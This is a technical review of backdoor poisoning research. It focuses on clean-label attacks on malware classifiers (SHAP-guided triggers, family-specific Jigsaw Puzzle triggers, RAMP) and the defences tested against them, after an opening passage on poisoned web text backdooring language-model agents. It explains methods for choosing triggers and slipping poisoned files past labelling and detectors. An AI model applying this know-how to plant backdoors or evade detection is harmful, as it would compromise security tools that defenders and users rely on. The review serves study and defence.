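Poisoned web text could affect the most people, since one successful attack on a major developer would reach everyone who uses its agents. Hu and colleagues provide direct evidence that the attack can work from start to finish, though this evidence comes from one team and from models far smaller than those in commercial agents. They also added the poisoned documents directly to an existing collection of web text, whereas a real attacker would have to get half a million documents past the developer's filters and any near-duplicate removal.

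With 100 times as much training text, the attacker would need 50 million poisoned documents if success depends on the poisoning rate, but perhaps still half a million if a near-constant number is enough. The experiments can't show which is true because every model was trained on the same amount of text.

Li, Liu and colleagues recommend that sites publish digital signatures with model weights, which would help developers recognise a fake download. A signature proves who released the weights and that nobody has changed them since. It would not reveal that a model was trained on poisoned web text, because a developer who was unaware of the poisoning would still sign the model.

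## Malware classifiers poisoned with correctly labelled files

In most attacks on code models, the attacker either publishes a wrongly described function that contains a trigger or trains the model on wrong outputs. An attacker who wants malware to pass as harmless usually can't do either, because security companies train their own classifiers and antivirus engines supply the labels. But the attacker can contribute files, and Severi and colleagues found that harmless files with correct labels are enough to plant a backdoor.

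### Files from strangers, labels from antivirus engines

A good malware classifier needs tens or hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes old versions, custom programs and the output of many compilers. Security companies therefore buy files from platforms that accept uploads from anyone. The best known is VirusTotal, which scans each file with more than 70 commercial antivirus engines. If enough engines flag a file, it enters the training data as malware. For EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs, the threshold was 40 engines.

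An attacker gains nothing by uploading malware that carries the trigger. The engines would probably recognise it, and the classifier would then learn to associate the trigger with malware. A clean-label attack uses harmless files instead:

1. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs and uploads them.
2. The engines find nothing wrong, so the files enter the training data with the correct label, "benign".
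3. A company trains its classifier on the files, and the classifier learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software.
4. The attacker adds the same trigger to malware and releases it.

AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a case in which someone sent manipulated files to VirusTotal. Researchers at the security company McAfee discovered that many variants of one ransomware file had been produced with a tool that rewrites program code. Some variants didn't run but still received the label of the original ransomware family. Odd files can therefore enter such a feed with an ordinary label, but the record doesn't describe a trigger or a classifier that the files damaged.

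Attackers may also have more control over labels than the clean-label approach assumes. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) hid a small, well-known malicious file inside harmless Android apps, where it never ran. On average, 20 antivirus engines then flagged each app as malware. With 1% of the training data poisoned this way, detectors performed about 15% worse when they had to keep false alarms low. With 0.015% poisoned, the attacker could make a detector flag one chosen harmless app, which might ruin a competitor's sales.

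This trick gives harmless files a false "malware" label. To plant a backdoor with false labels, an attacker would need malware labelled "benign", and would first have to get that malware past dozens of engines. An attacker who can already do that has much less need for a backdoor, so clean-label poisoning is still the more natural way to hide malware.

### How SHAP values guide the attacker

The trigger in this attack is a set of features, each set to a chosen value, such as a certain number of web addresses in the file. Choosing the features and values is difficult because the poisoned files already look harmless, so a classifier can label the files correctly from their other features and never learn the trigger. Severi and colleagues therefore looked for features and values that strongly influence the classifier's decisions.

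They found them with SHAP values, a standard method for explaining a model's output. For each file, the method gives every feature a number that says how far it pushed the decision and in which direction. A positive value pushes towards "malware" and a negative one towards "benign". Added together, the values give the classifier's score for the file:

score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is a starting value that is the same for every file, and φ₁ to φ_M are the SHAP values of the M features. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a probability that the file is malware.

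The table below shows six invented files with four features each. SHAP values are in brackets, and φ₀ is zero. A section is one of the blocks that make up a Windows program, and a linker is the tool that assembles the program.

| File | Web addresses | Writable sections | Linker version | File paths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmless | 2 (−0.4) | 3 (−0.8) | 9 (−0.6) | 5 (−0.6) | −2.4 |
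| B, harmless | 2 (−0.4) | 3 (−0.8) | 9 (−0.6) | 5 (−0.5) | −2.3 |
| C, harmless | 2 (−0.3) | 3 (−0.7) | 8 (−0.5) | 0 (+0.3) | −1.2 |
| D, harmless | 14 (−0.3) | 1 (−0.2) | 6 (+0.1) | 5 (−0.4) | −0.8 |
| E, malware | 30 (+1.6) | 1 (−0.1) | 8 (−0.1) | 60 (+1.1) | +2.5 |
| F, malware | 30 (+1.4) | 2 (+0.3) | 6 (+0.2) | 60 (+0.9) | +2.8 |
| Sum, ignoring signs | 4.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 3.8 | |
| Sum, with signs | +1.6 | −2.3 | −1.5 | +0.8 | |

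File A's score of −2.4 means an 8% probability of malware, and file F's +2.8 means 94%. Suppose the attacker wants a trigger with two features.

The independent strategy looks for places where the classifier has little evidence either way. The attacker first picks the features with the most influence in either direction, which are web addresses (4.4) and file paths (3.8). The attacker then chooses a value for each one separately, from the values that occur in harmless files. One rule takes the rarest value, which is 14 web addresses and 0 file paths. A second rule balances how common a value is against how strongly the classifier reacts to it, by taking the value with the smallest

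1/c + sum of |φ|

where c is the number of files with that value and the sum covers those files. For web addresses, 14 gives 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, and 2 gives 1/3 + 1.1 = 1.43, so 14 wins again. For file paths, 0 also wins, with 1.3 against 1.83.

None of the six files has both 14 web addresses and no file paths, so when the attacker adds poisoned files with this combination, every file in the data that has it is labelled "benign". The trigger also overwrites the features that most strongly indicate malware. In file F, web addresses and file paths contribute +2.3 of the total score of +2.8.

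The greedy strategy copies a combination of feature values that is already common in harmless files. The attacker starts with the feature that points most strongly towards "benign", meaning the one with the lowest signed sum of φ. This is writable sections (−2.3). The attacker sets it to 3, the value with the smallest 1/c + sum of φ, then keeps only the files with three writable sections (A, B and C) and repeats the process on them. Among these files, linker version has the lowest sum (−1.7), and its best value is 9.

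Files A and B already have three writable sections and linker version 9, so a poisoned file with this trigger looks ordinary. But if the attacker adds the trigger to file F, its 30 web addresses and 60 file paths remain and are still evidence of malware.

The same contrast appeared in the real data. With the independent strategy, three or four features were usually enough to form a combination that no clean file had. Greedy triggers with up to 32 features still matched hundreds or thousands of real files.

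### Results on EMBER

Severi and colleagues first let the attacker change any feature. One of their two targets was LightGBM, a classifier made of many small decision trees. With 6,000 of the 600,000 training files poisoned, its accuracy on triggered malware, in per cent, was:

| Features in the trigger | Independent, second rule | Independent, rarest values | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 30.9 | 54.3 |
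| 8 | 2.8 | 14.9 | 23.7 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The greedy strategy was clearly weaker with short triggers, but all three attacks were almost perfect with 16-feature triggers. At that size, even a quarter as many poisoned files (1,500) reduced accuracy to below 5%.

The other target was a neural network with four layers, which needed longer triggers. At the same poisoning rate, its accuracy on triggered malware was:

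| Features in the trigger | Independent, second rule | Independent, rarest values | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 36.8 | 33.5 | 11.1 |
| 32 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 5.1 |
| 128 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The greedy strategy did best here, though poisoning may not explain all of its effect. Increasing the number of poisoned files from 3,000 to 12,000 should normally make a backdoor stronger, but it barely changed the results. With 16 features, accuracy fell from 11.7% to 10.6%, and with 128 it stayed at about 0.7%.

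One possible explanation is evasion. A greedy trigger consists of values typical of harmless files, and enough of them might fool a clean network too. The researchers counted only malware that the clean network had recognised, but it is unclear whether the network still recognised those files once the trigger was added. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), makes this explanation more plausible. In a related attack on classifiers of network traffic, one trigger that imitated harmless traffic fooled even an unpoisoned neural network.

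For the independent triggers with 16 features and the second rule, the same increase in poisoned files weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 21.0% to 53.8%. The study doesn't explain this result, but it reports that a clean network often mistook harmless files with these triggers for malware, so training had to reverse a strong tendency to treat them as malware.

An attacker normally can't calculate SHAP values for a company's private classifier, but can train a surrogate, a substitute model that uses the same features. Severi and colleagues used the neural network as a surrogate to choose a 16-feature greedy trigger, then poisoned LightGBM's training data with that trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1%, this lowered LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware by about 82 percentage points. Triggers chosen with LightGBM also worked on the neural network. In another test, limiting the attacker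 to a fifth of the training data changed the result by about four points.

The attacker still has to know which features the company measures. This is easy for public datasets like EMBER, but a company may keep its own list secret. The researchers acknowledge this limitation but argue that the structure of a program file makes many of the features predictable.

### From a list of numbers to a working program

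In the tests so far, the attacker changed the list of numbers that describes a file. A real attacker has to change the file itself so that it produces those numbers, and this requirement ruled out most of the 2,351 features.

The great majority of EMBER's features come from hashing, which sorts items such as text strings into a fixed number of groups and counts the items in each group. The sorting is practically impossible to reverse, so an attacker can't easily work out which strings would produce the desired counts. Excluding these features left 35, some of which depend on one another. For example, adding a writable section also increases the total number of sections, so a trigger might combine two values that no file can have at once. After removing such conflicts, Severi and colleagues had 17 features that their tool could change freely.

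They describe the resulting loss of effectiveness as slight, but some of their own figures suggest otherwise. With 16 features of the attacker's choice, accuracy on triggered malware had fallen to 0.02% for LightGBM. With the 17 editable ones and the same poisoning rate, the figures in their tests of defences were much higher:

| Classifier | Strategy | Accuracy on triggered malware, 1% poisoned |
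|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Independent, second rule | 55.8% |
| LightGBM | Independent, rarest values | 59.4% |
| LightGBM | Greedy | 83.2% |
| Neural network | Independent, rarest values | 41.0% |
| Neural network | Greedy | 84.6% |

The study's figures are not fully consistent. An attacker who could only query LightGBM, using the second rule, reduced accuracy to 44.6%. The researchers call this attacker slightly weaker than one with full access, yet the table lists a higher accuracy, 55.8%, under full access. Results probably varied considerably between runs. Either way, a restricted attacker got at best roughly half of the triggered malware past LightGBM, compared with nearly all of it before.

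Attackers with less information did even worse. When they used a surrogate and only the 17 features, accuracy was 54.5% for LightGBM and 56.8% for the neural network. In the hardest case, where the attacker also had only a fifth of the training data and used the greedy strategy, LightGBM's accuracy fell by about 11 points at a poisoning rate of 1% and by about 40 points at 4%.

The researchers next checked whether altered programs still worked. They tried to add a trigger to 100 harmless programs and 100 pieces of malware, once for LightGBM and once for the neural network. Between a quarter and a third of the harmless programs couldn't carry the trigger, and malware failed at a similar rate. The main reason was file size, because padding can enlarge a file but there is no safe way to shrink one.

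They ran the rest in a sandbox, an isolated system that monitors what a program does. Every altered harmless program still behaved harmlessly, and two commercial antivirus engines flagged none of them. The attack would fail if the poisoned files lost their "benign" label. Of the altered malware, 61–66% still behaved maliciously. The trigger didn't cause all the failures, because the sandbox had recognised only 93 of the 100 malware samples before any changes.

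Overall, 47 of the 100 pieces of malware could carry the LightGBM trigger and still do harm. An attacker can test altered malware privately and release only the copies that work, or write new malware to fit the trigger from the start. The low success rate would be a bigger problem for someone who had to use one particular program.

### PDF files and Android apps

Severi and colleagues also tried the greedy strategy on two other file types, with similar limits on what the attacker could change:

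| | PDF files | Android apps |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 10,000 files, half of them malicious | 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps |
| Features | 135 | About 545,000, each present or absent |
| Classifier | Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | Linear support vector machine (a weighted sum of features) |
| Features in the trigger | 30 | 30 |
| Poisoning rate | 1.5% | 2% |
| Accuracy on triggered malware | 21.1% | 42.9% |

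The PDF attack was strong on average but unreliable at low poisoning rates. The researchers blame the unreliability on the small dataset and on bugs in the editing tool, which limited them to files the tool had altered correctly.

Android apps needed more preparation because each app has so few of the features. The attacker narrowed the list to 991 features and trained a LightGBM surrogate on them to calculate the SHAP values. To keep the apps working, the attacker could only add entries to the file in which an app lists the permissions and hardware it needs. Unused entries should be harmless to the app, though a long list of unnecessary permissions might look suspicious to a person. Accuracy on clean apps changed by no more than 0.03%.

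These two results make it less likely that the attack depends on something specific to Windows programs or EMBER. However, both tests used old, small datasets, and neither involved a commercial detector.

### Filtering the training files

A company could try to remove the poisoned files before training. Severi and colleagues tested three filters against triggers that used the 17 editable features. They assumed the defender would expect an attacker to choose influential features, so the filters examined only the 32 most important ones.

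Isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features and treats a file as an anomaly if it ends up alone after only a few splits. HDBSCAN clusters files that lie close together, because files with the same trigger should form a tight group. The third filter used spectral signatures, which defenders have also tried on poisoned code.

| Classifier and strategy | Filter | Poisoned files removed, of 6,000 | Harmless files removed | Accuracy on triggered malware, before → after |
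|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, independent (second rule) | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 55.8% → 99.2% |
| LightGBM, independent (second rule) | Clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 55.8% → 70.6% |
| LightGBM, independent (second rule) | Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 55.8% → 66.8% |
| LightGBM, greedy | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83.2% → 83.7% |
| LightGBM, greedy | Clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 83.2% → 84.3% |
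| LightGBM, greedy | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 83.2% → 79.3% |
| Neural network, independent (rarest values) | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 14,512 | 41.0% → 99.99% |
| Neural network, greedy | Isolation forest | 175 | 13,289 | 84.6% → 80.3% |

Isolation forest found every file poisoned with the independent strategy. It also removed about 4–5% of the harmless files, a loss that a company with plenty of data could probably tolerate. Against the greedy strategy, it did no better than chance. On LightGBM's data, it removed 3.4% of the poisoned files and about 3% of the harmless ones.

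The other two filters, clustering and spectral signatures, performed poorly. Clustering discarded around a third of the harmless files but left many of the poisoned ones. Spectral signatures removed 15% of the harmless files and 16% of the independent strategy's poisoned files, again roughly what random selection would achieve. Decision trees have none of the internal representations that this method normally examines, so the researchers applied it to the features themselves. Severi and colleagues later gave this as the reason such methods fail on malware data.

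Isolation forest's success also depended on the short list of 32 features. With all 2,351 features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files, presumably because its random splits rarely used the trigger's features. When run on all the features of Android apps and PDF files, it found none of the poisoned apps and 12.5% of the poisoned PDFs. The short list helps because attackers using the independent strategy deliberately choose influential features, which a defender would check first.

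### Is the stealthier attack worth using?

The independent strategy works better when there is no filter. With the editable features and a poisoning rate of 1%, it got about 44% of triggered malware past LightGBM, compared with 17% for the greedy strategy. If the company uses isolation forest on the right features, however, the independent strategy barely works and the greedy one is unaffected, so the greedy strategy is safer for an attacker who might face a filter.

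The 2024 paper by Severi and colleagues found a similar gap on a tenth of EMBER, about 60,000 files. Without any defence, LightGBM passed these percentages of triggered malware as harmless:

| Poisoning rate | Independent strategies | Greedy strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 34.3 | 9.1 |
| 2% | 59.4 | 19.2 |
| 4% | 98.7 | 49.0 |

The greedy strategy needed roughly three to four times as many poisoned files to match the independent strategies. An attacker could compensate by uploading more files, but one per cent of a ten-million-file feed is 100,000 files, and a sudden wave of uploads might attract attention. The attacker would need far fewer if the number required stays nearly constant as the training set grows, as it did for some language models. These studies of malware classifiers didn't test this by holding the number of poisoned files fixed while adding clean ones.

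A backdoor that succeeds 9% or 17% of the time can still be of some use, because the attacker can apply the trigger to many pieces of malware and the company has no obvious reason to suspect a backdoor when a few get through. But ordinary evasion can also get some malware past a classifier, without poisoning a feed months in advance, so a backdoor with these success rates may not be worth the effort.

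Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, tested whether an attacker could have both strength and stealth. They kept the trigger's features fixed and compared eight ways of choosing the values. The victims were LightGBM classifiers trained on parts of two datasets, EMBER 2018 and the newer EMBER 2024. They poisoned 1% of the training files, choosing either harmless files at random or harmless files that resembled malware. These are the results for four of the methods, in per cent:

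| Dataset | Values in the trigger | Success, random files | Success, malware-like files | Malware-like poisoned files found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER 2018 | Independent, second rule | 69.7 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| EMBER 2018 | Greedy | 46.9 | 86.9 | 0 |
| EMBER 2018 | Weak influence, seen together | 28.8 | 79.3 | 1.1 |
| EMBER 2018 | 95th percentile | 45.6 | 93.7 | 6.3 |
| EMBER 2024 | Independent, second rule | 15.4 | 99.0 | 100 |
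| EMBER 2024 | Greedy | 7.2 | 72.3 | 2.6 |
| EMBER 2024 | Weak influence, seen together | 11.4 | 98.9 | 10.3 |
| EMBER 2024 | 95th percentile | 9.7 | 92.7 | 29.1 |

The success rates are for classifiers trained without a filter, and the last column shows how many of the poisoned files isolation forest would have removed. The third method in each group gives priority to values that have little influence on the classifier but tend to occur together. The fourth sets each feature to the 95th percentile of its distribution.

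On both datasets, isolation forest again found nearly all the files from the independent strategy and almost none from the greedy one. Utomo and colleagues present the third and fourth methods as the best compromise, which is reasonable for EMBER 2024, but on EMBER 2018 the greedy strategy beat the third method on both success and stealth. The ranking of the stealthier methods is uncertain because they ran each setting only three times and some results varied by nearly 20 points. They changed only the lists of numbers and did not build working programs.

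The choice of which files to poison mattered more than many of the choices of values. On EMBER 2024, the greedy strategy's success rate rose from 7% to 72% when the poisoned files resembled malware, and isolation forest still found fewer than 3% of them. This is evidence against the view that stealthy attacks must be weak.

### Making harmless files look more like malware

Malware-like files probably help because they are hard for the classifier to label. An ordinary harmless file has many features that indicate "benign", so the classifier can learn its label without the trigger. If the other features indicate malware, the trigger becomes the most reliable indicator of the "benign" label.

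*RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to detectors that read a file's raw bytes instead of a list of features. The attacker adds up to 20,000 bytes to a harmless program without changing how it runs, then repeatedly adjusts them to raise the detector's malware score, rather than searching for harmless files that already resemble malware. The trigger, a short sequence of bytes, goes in a different part of the file. The attacker must be able to see the detector's score but doesn't need to know its design. For each file, the search runs for 50 rounds and tries 20 candidates per round.

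The researchers fine-tuned two public detectors on 32,000 files, 320 of them poisoned. On MalConv, an early detector of this type, a trigger in unmodified harmless files succeeded 5% of the time. Reshaping the files raised the average success rate to 65–73%, depending on where the extra bytes went. On its successor, MalConvGCG, the rate rose from 10% to about 14%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Combining the reshaped files with a trigger from an earlier attack, however, raised the success rate on MalConvGCG from 65% to over 99% at the same poisoning rate.

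A harmless file that looks too much like malware could lose its "benign" label and spoil the attack. Xin and colleagues therefore submitted 200 of their poisoned files to VirusTotal, where only 1% triggered five or more engines. When they started the search from pieces of real malware instead of random bytes, 97% did. The antivirus engines evidently relied on different signs from the detector under attack, and the attacker exploits this difference.

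The evidence that these files still work is weaker than in the original study on EMBER. Xin and colleagues confirmed that samples of the poisoned programs had a valid structure but didn't run them, reasoning that their changes shouldn't affect how a program behaves. In the earlier sandbox test, more than a third of the altered malware no longer behaved maliciously.

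## Malware backdoors that protect only one family, and later defences

The SHAP-guided attack on EMBER used a trigger that works on any malware. A defender can search for such a trigger because it changes the classifier's response to a wide range of files. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed in *Jigsaw Puzzle* that an existing detector could find these backdoors. They then designed a trigger to protect a single malware family (a group of programs that share code or an author) while helping other malware as little as possible.

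### Searching for a trigger that works on everything

The detector, MNTD, examines trained classifiers instead of training files. The defender trains thousands of practice classifiers, half of them clean and half with backdoors that use random triggers, and runs them all on the same inputs. The defender then trains another model to recognise backdoored classifiers by their outputs, and uses it to check the suspect classifier. The defender doesn't need to know the real trigger, as long as it affects the outputs in a similar way to the random ones.

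Yang and colleagues trained 4,608 practice classifiers for MNTD on 2% of EMBER's clean training data. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a backdoored classifier as more suspicious than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Isolation forest had missed almost all of the greedy strategy's poisoned files, but MNTD scored 0.92 against that strategy. It helped the defender that the attacker had poisoned 4% of the training data and that MNTD was trained only on features an attacker could edit.

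### Completing a family's pattern

Malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's malware but their own, so the new attack is designed to protect only one author's programs. These programs usually have features in common. The attacker looks for a trigger that makes the classifier label a program benign only if the program also has those features.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on Android apps. They described each app with Drebin features, which record whether it contains a particular permission, function call or other element. A trigger m is a set of features to switch on. The attacker chooses m to minimise

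λ₁L_T + λ₂L_R + λ₃L_B + λ₄|m|

Each L measures how far the classifier's outputs on triggered apps are from those the attacker wants, which are "benign" for the target family T, "malware" for the remaining malware R, and "benign" for harmless apps B. The last term keeps the number of features in the trigger small. The researchers set λ₁ to 5 and both λ₂ and λ₃ to 1, giving the most weight to protecting the family.

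A trigger's effect depends on the poisoned classifier, which in turn depends on the trigger, so the attacker alternates between improving the trigger and retraining a local classifier. The attacker then discards this classifier, adds the trigger to harmless apps and uploads them with their correct labels.

These poisoned apps include no malware, so the classifier cannot learn directly from them which family to protect. The selectivity has to come from the choice of trigger. In a classifier that only added up its features, a trigger would lower every app's malware score by roughly the same amount. The network in this study has a hidden layer, so one feature's effect can depend on others, and a trigger can have more influence on apps with the family's usual features.

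### Results on lists of features

The data consisted of 134,759 harmless apps and 14,775 malicious ones from AndroZoo, a large public collection, dated between January 2015 and October 2016. The malware came from 400 families. Yang and colleagues poisoned only 0.1% of the training data and attacked on behalf of ten families in turn:

| Protected family | Samples | Features in the trigger | Success on the family | Success on other malware |
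|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 34 | 20 | 97.7% | 18.3% |
| Mobisec | 48 | 20 | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Adwo | 60 | 34 | 81.0% | 28.2% |
| Youmi | 65 | 26 | 80.0% | 47.6% |
| Cussul | 117 | 23 | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 23 | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Anydown | 188 | 17 | 95.9% | 14.0% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 18 | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Revmob | 631 | 46 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 47 | 74.2% | 12.3% |

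On average, the trigger worked on 89% of the protected family and 33% of other malware. It was clearly selective for Leadbolt, but for three families it also hid at least half of the malware outside the family. The backdoored classifier flagged at most 0.09% of harmless apps that carried the trigger, and its F1 score on ordinary apps stayed within 0.003 of the clean classifier's 0.926.

The attacker didn't need the company's exact data or model. With only 10% of the training data, the attack succeeded on 95% of Mobisec and 75% of Leadbolt, but only 49% of Tencentprotect. With a much smaller local network, it succeeded on at least 90% of each family, but the Leadbolt trigger then also worked on 66% of other malware.

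### Four detectors

Yang and colleagues tested the attack against four detectors. For STRIP and MNTD, they also report results for a universal trigger made from the features that point most strongly towards "benign":

| Detector | What it looks for | AUC, universal trigger | Result for three family-specific triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Inputs whose label stays the same when mixed with other inputs | 0.80 | AUC 0.40–0.49 |
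| MNTD | Classifiers that respond like backdoored practice models | 0.96 | AUC 0.52–0.55 |
| Activation clustering | A small, separate group of samples inside the network | Not reported | No clear difference between clean and poisoned classifiers |
| Neural Cleanse | An unusually small trigger that works on everything | Not reported | 20–28 features in poisoned classifiers, 21 in clean ones |

The results for activation clustering and Neural Cleanse provide little evidence that selectivity helps a backdoor evade detection, because both methods may also have failed on the universal trigger. Neural Cleanse is designed for classifiers with many labels, where one unusually small trigger stands out from the rest, but a malware classifier has only two labels.

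MNTD gives the most informative comparison, but selectivity may not fully explain its failure. It also missed the Cussul trigger, which was hardly selective, since it worked on two-thirds of other malware. The researchers conclude that even this much selectivity is enough to avoid detection. Another possible reason is that the family-specific triggers could use any of 10,000 features, so the random triggers used to train MNTD may have resembled them less. Testing a universal trigger built from the same range of features, at the same poisoning rate, would help separate the two explanations.

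Poisoning may not have been necessary, because Neural Cleanse found a set of 21 features that made more than 99% of inputs look benign even to the clean classifier. An attacker who found such a set could use it to evade detection, but would need good access to the classifier or a close substitute, and a real app might not be able to carry all the features.

### From features to real apps

To put a trigger in an actual app, the attacker has to add code that produces the right features without breaking the app. Yang and colleagues searched harmless apps for such code and found it for 2,171 of the 10,000 features. The search took 144 hours, but an attacker could reuse the results for any family. Inserted code often adds unwanted features too, so the attacker chooses the pieces that add the fewest.

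With these restrictions and side effects included, the results were:

| Protected family | Features in the trigger | Success on the family | Success on other malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 31 | 92.5% | 13.3% |
| Leadbolt | 6 | 79.1% | 4.1% |
| Tencentprotect | 53 | 92.0% | 41.8% |

MNTD did no better than guessing even when the researchers gave it the list of 2,171 usable features. The attack was nearly as strong as before for two families, but weaker for Leadbolt.

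However, Yang and colleagues do not report running the altered apps or checking whether antivirus engines still labelled the poisoned ones "benign". They took code only from harmless apps to reduce the risk that the label would change. In the earlier sandbox test, altering Windows malware often broke it, and the same could happen to these apps.

### When selectivity is a disadvantage

An attacker can protect one family only if its features set it apart from other malware. Cussul and Tencentprotect shared many features with other families, so their triggers also hid much of the malware in those families. A small trigger often failed to protect Airpush apps because it couldn't outweigh their many signs of malware. Changing the weights in the formula raised success on Airpush from 74% to 91%, but also raised it on other malware from 12% to 42%.

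The attacker also has to choose the family in advance, design the trigger around existing samples, and then wait for a company to collect the poisoned apps and retrain its classifier. By then, antivirus companies may know the old version of the malware, so its author may need to rewrite it. A new version without the family's usual features might lose the protection. A universal trigger would suit an author who often changes malware or wants to sell the backdoor to others.

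Yang and colleagues showed that the attack can work even if the company already knows the family. When they added two-thirds of the family's samples to the training data, correctly labelled as malware, the attack still succeeded on 88–99.6% of the rest. But they deliberately split the apps at random to exclude the effects of changing malware, so the training and test samples came from the same 22 months. The experiment therefore can't show whether a trigger would still work on later versions of the malware. Training on apps from 2015 and testing on the same families in 2016 would have been more informative.

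A defender could search for a separate trigger for each family. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond by splitting a family into smaller groups, each with its own trigger. They also suggest removing features that identify particular families, so that all malware looks more alike to the classifier. They report no experimental results for either defence.

### Universal triggers with very few files

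A universal trigger may need far fewer poisoned files than the SHAP-guided attack used. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) report in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* that poisoning 0.01% of the harmless training files reduced accuracy on triggered malware to nearly zero. They say one file was enough for EMBER and ten for Drebin.

Tian and colleagues' attack uses feature values that almost no files have. Some features can take any value from 0 to 65,535, and most of those values are unused. The classifier can link a rare value to "benign" more strongly than a common one, because it has to correctly label all the files that share the common value. The attacker also chooses which harmless files to poison by measuring how different each one is from the rest of its class. They found that the choice of files mattered more than the number, and that adding many badly chosen files could weaken the attack.

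The attacker in these experiments always knows which features the company measures, but may not know its training data or type of model. If a real attacker also knows the features and can succeed with so few files, they have less need for a family-specific trigger to avoid detection, at least by methods that search the training data.

### What later defences need

Tian and colleagues tested eight existing defences. Five were ineffective, and the others either damaged the classifier's performance or worked only on certain datasets. They then developed subspace compression, which removes the sparse regions of the feature data. They report that it made classifiers more robust and allowed some of the failed defences to work. However, it may also remove rare values that help classifiers recognise unusual software.

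Two other defences act at different stages. Severi and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, clean the training data. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, repair a network after training. Neither defence requires the trigger, but each has other requirements:

| Defence | What the defender needs | What has to be true of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace compression | Control over the features and training | The trigger depends on rare values |
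| Cleaning the training data | The full training set and time to retrain repeatedly | The largest group of harmless files and all files labelled as malware are clean, and the trigger uses influential features |
| PBP | A neural network, access to its weights and a small set of trusted files | The backdoor depends on a limited part of the network |

Severi and colleagues argue that trusted files are expensive in security work because experts have to analyse them. Nguyen and colleagues reply that a defender can collect enough from public malware archives and have someone else check the labels. But a clean-label attack leaves the labels correct, so checking them would not reveal a trigger.

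### Cleaning the training data without trusted files

Severi and colleagues group harmless files that have similar values for the 16 most influential features. Files with the same trigger should end up in the same small groups. The defender trains a classifier on the largest group and all the malware, then measures its error on every other group. The defender adds the groups with the lowest error to the training set and repeats the process until the set includes 80% of the groups.

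A poisoned group should have a high error until the classifier trains on it, and then the error should drop sharply. The defender therefore looks for unusually large drops. The defender can then discard suspicious groups or "patch" them by replacing their most influential features with values from files that appear clean.

On a tenth of EMBER, the attack success rates against LightGBM, in per cent, were:

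| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defence | Discarding groups | Patching groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 34.3 | 6.5 | 36.1 |
| Independent | 2% | 59.4 | 6.4 | 47.2 |
| Independent | 4% | 98.7 | 7.0 | Not reported |
| Greedy | 1% | 9.1 | 1.8 | 36.0 |
| Greedy | 2% | 19.2 | 1.5 | 36.4 |
| Greedy | 4% | 49.0 | 1.5 | Not reported |

Discarding groups worked well against both strategies. Patching preserved more data but made the greedy attack more successful. After discarding, the classifier flagged 2.0–2.4% of harmless files as malware, compared with about 1.7% after patching. At 2%, scanning a million harmless files would produce 20,000 false alarms.

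Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade the search by mixing influential and unimportant features, though this would probably make the attack less successful. They did not test their defence against Jigsaw Puzzle, which may already do this to some extent because it doesn't choose features for their general influence.

### Repairing a network after training

PBP is for someone who has a finished network and can't retrain it from the original data. The defender first trains a new network on trusted files while making its internal activity resemble that of the suspect network. The weights that this training pushes hardest probably contain the backdoor. The defender then adds random noise to the suspect network and fine-tunes it on the trusted files. In every other round, the defender reverses the updates to the suspicious weights, which should make the network unlearn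 the backdoor.

Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%, using trusted files equal to 10% of the training data:

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Accuracy on clean files, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-guided, EMBER | 98.8–99.4% | 15.4–17.8% | About 99.0% → 96.5% |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, AndroZoo | 82.9–99.9% | 0.9–13.3% | About 98.6% → 96.8% |

Nguyen and colleagues claim in their abstract that attack success fell from 100% to "almost 0%", which fits only their best Android results. The loss of accuracy is also serious because, they say, it comes from flagging more harmless files. Half of EMBER's test files are harmless, so if all the extra errors were on harmless files, the network would flag about another 5% of them. Further training on the trusted Android apps recovered some of the accuracy, and attack success stayed below 9%.

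It is unclear how much of the attack's original success on EMBER came from a backdoor, because Nguyen and colleagues found that the same trigger fooled an unpoisoned network nearly 90% of the time. This supports the suspicion that greedy triggers work largely by evasion on neural networks. PBP therefore made the network more resistant to the trigger than an unpoisoned one, possibly by making it more likely to classify any file as malware. The Jigsaw Puzzle trigger, by contrast, worked on only 0.01% of malware in an unpoisoned network, so its success depends on poisoning.

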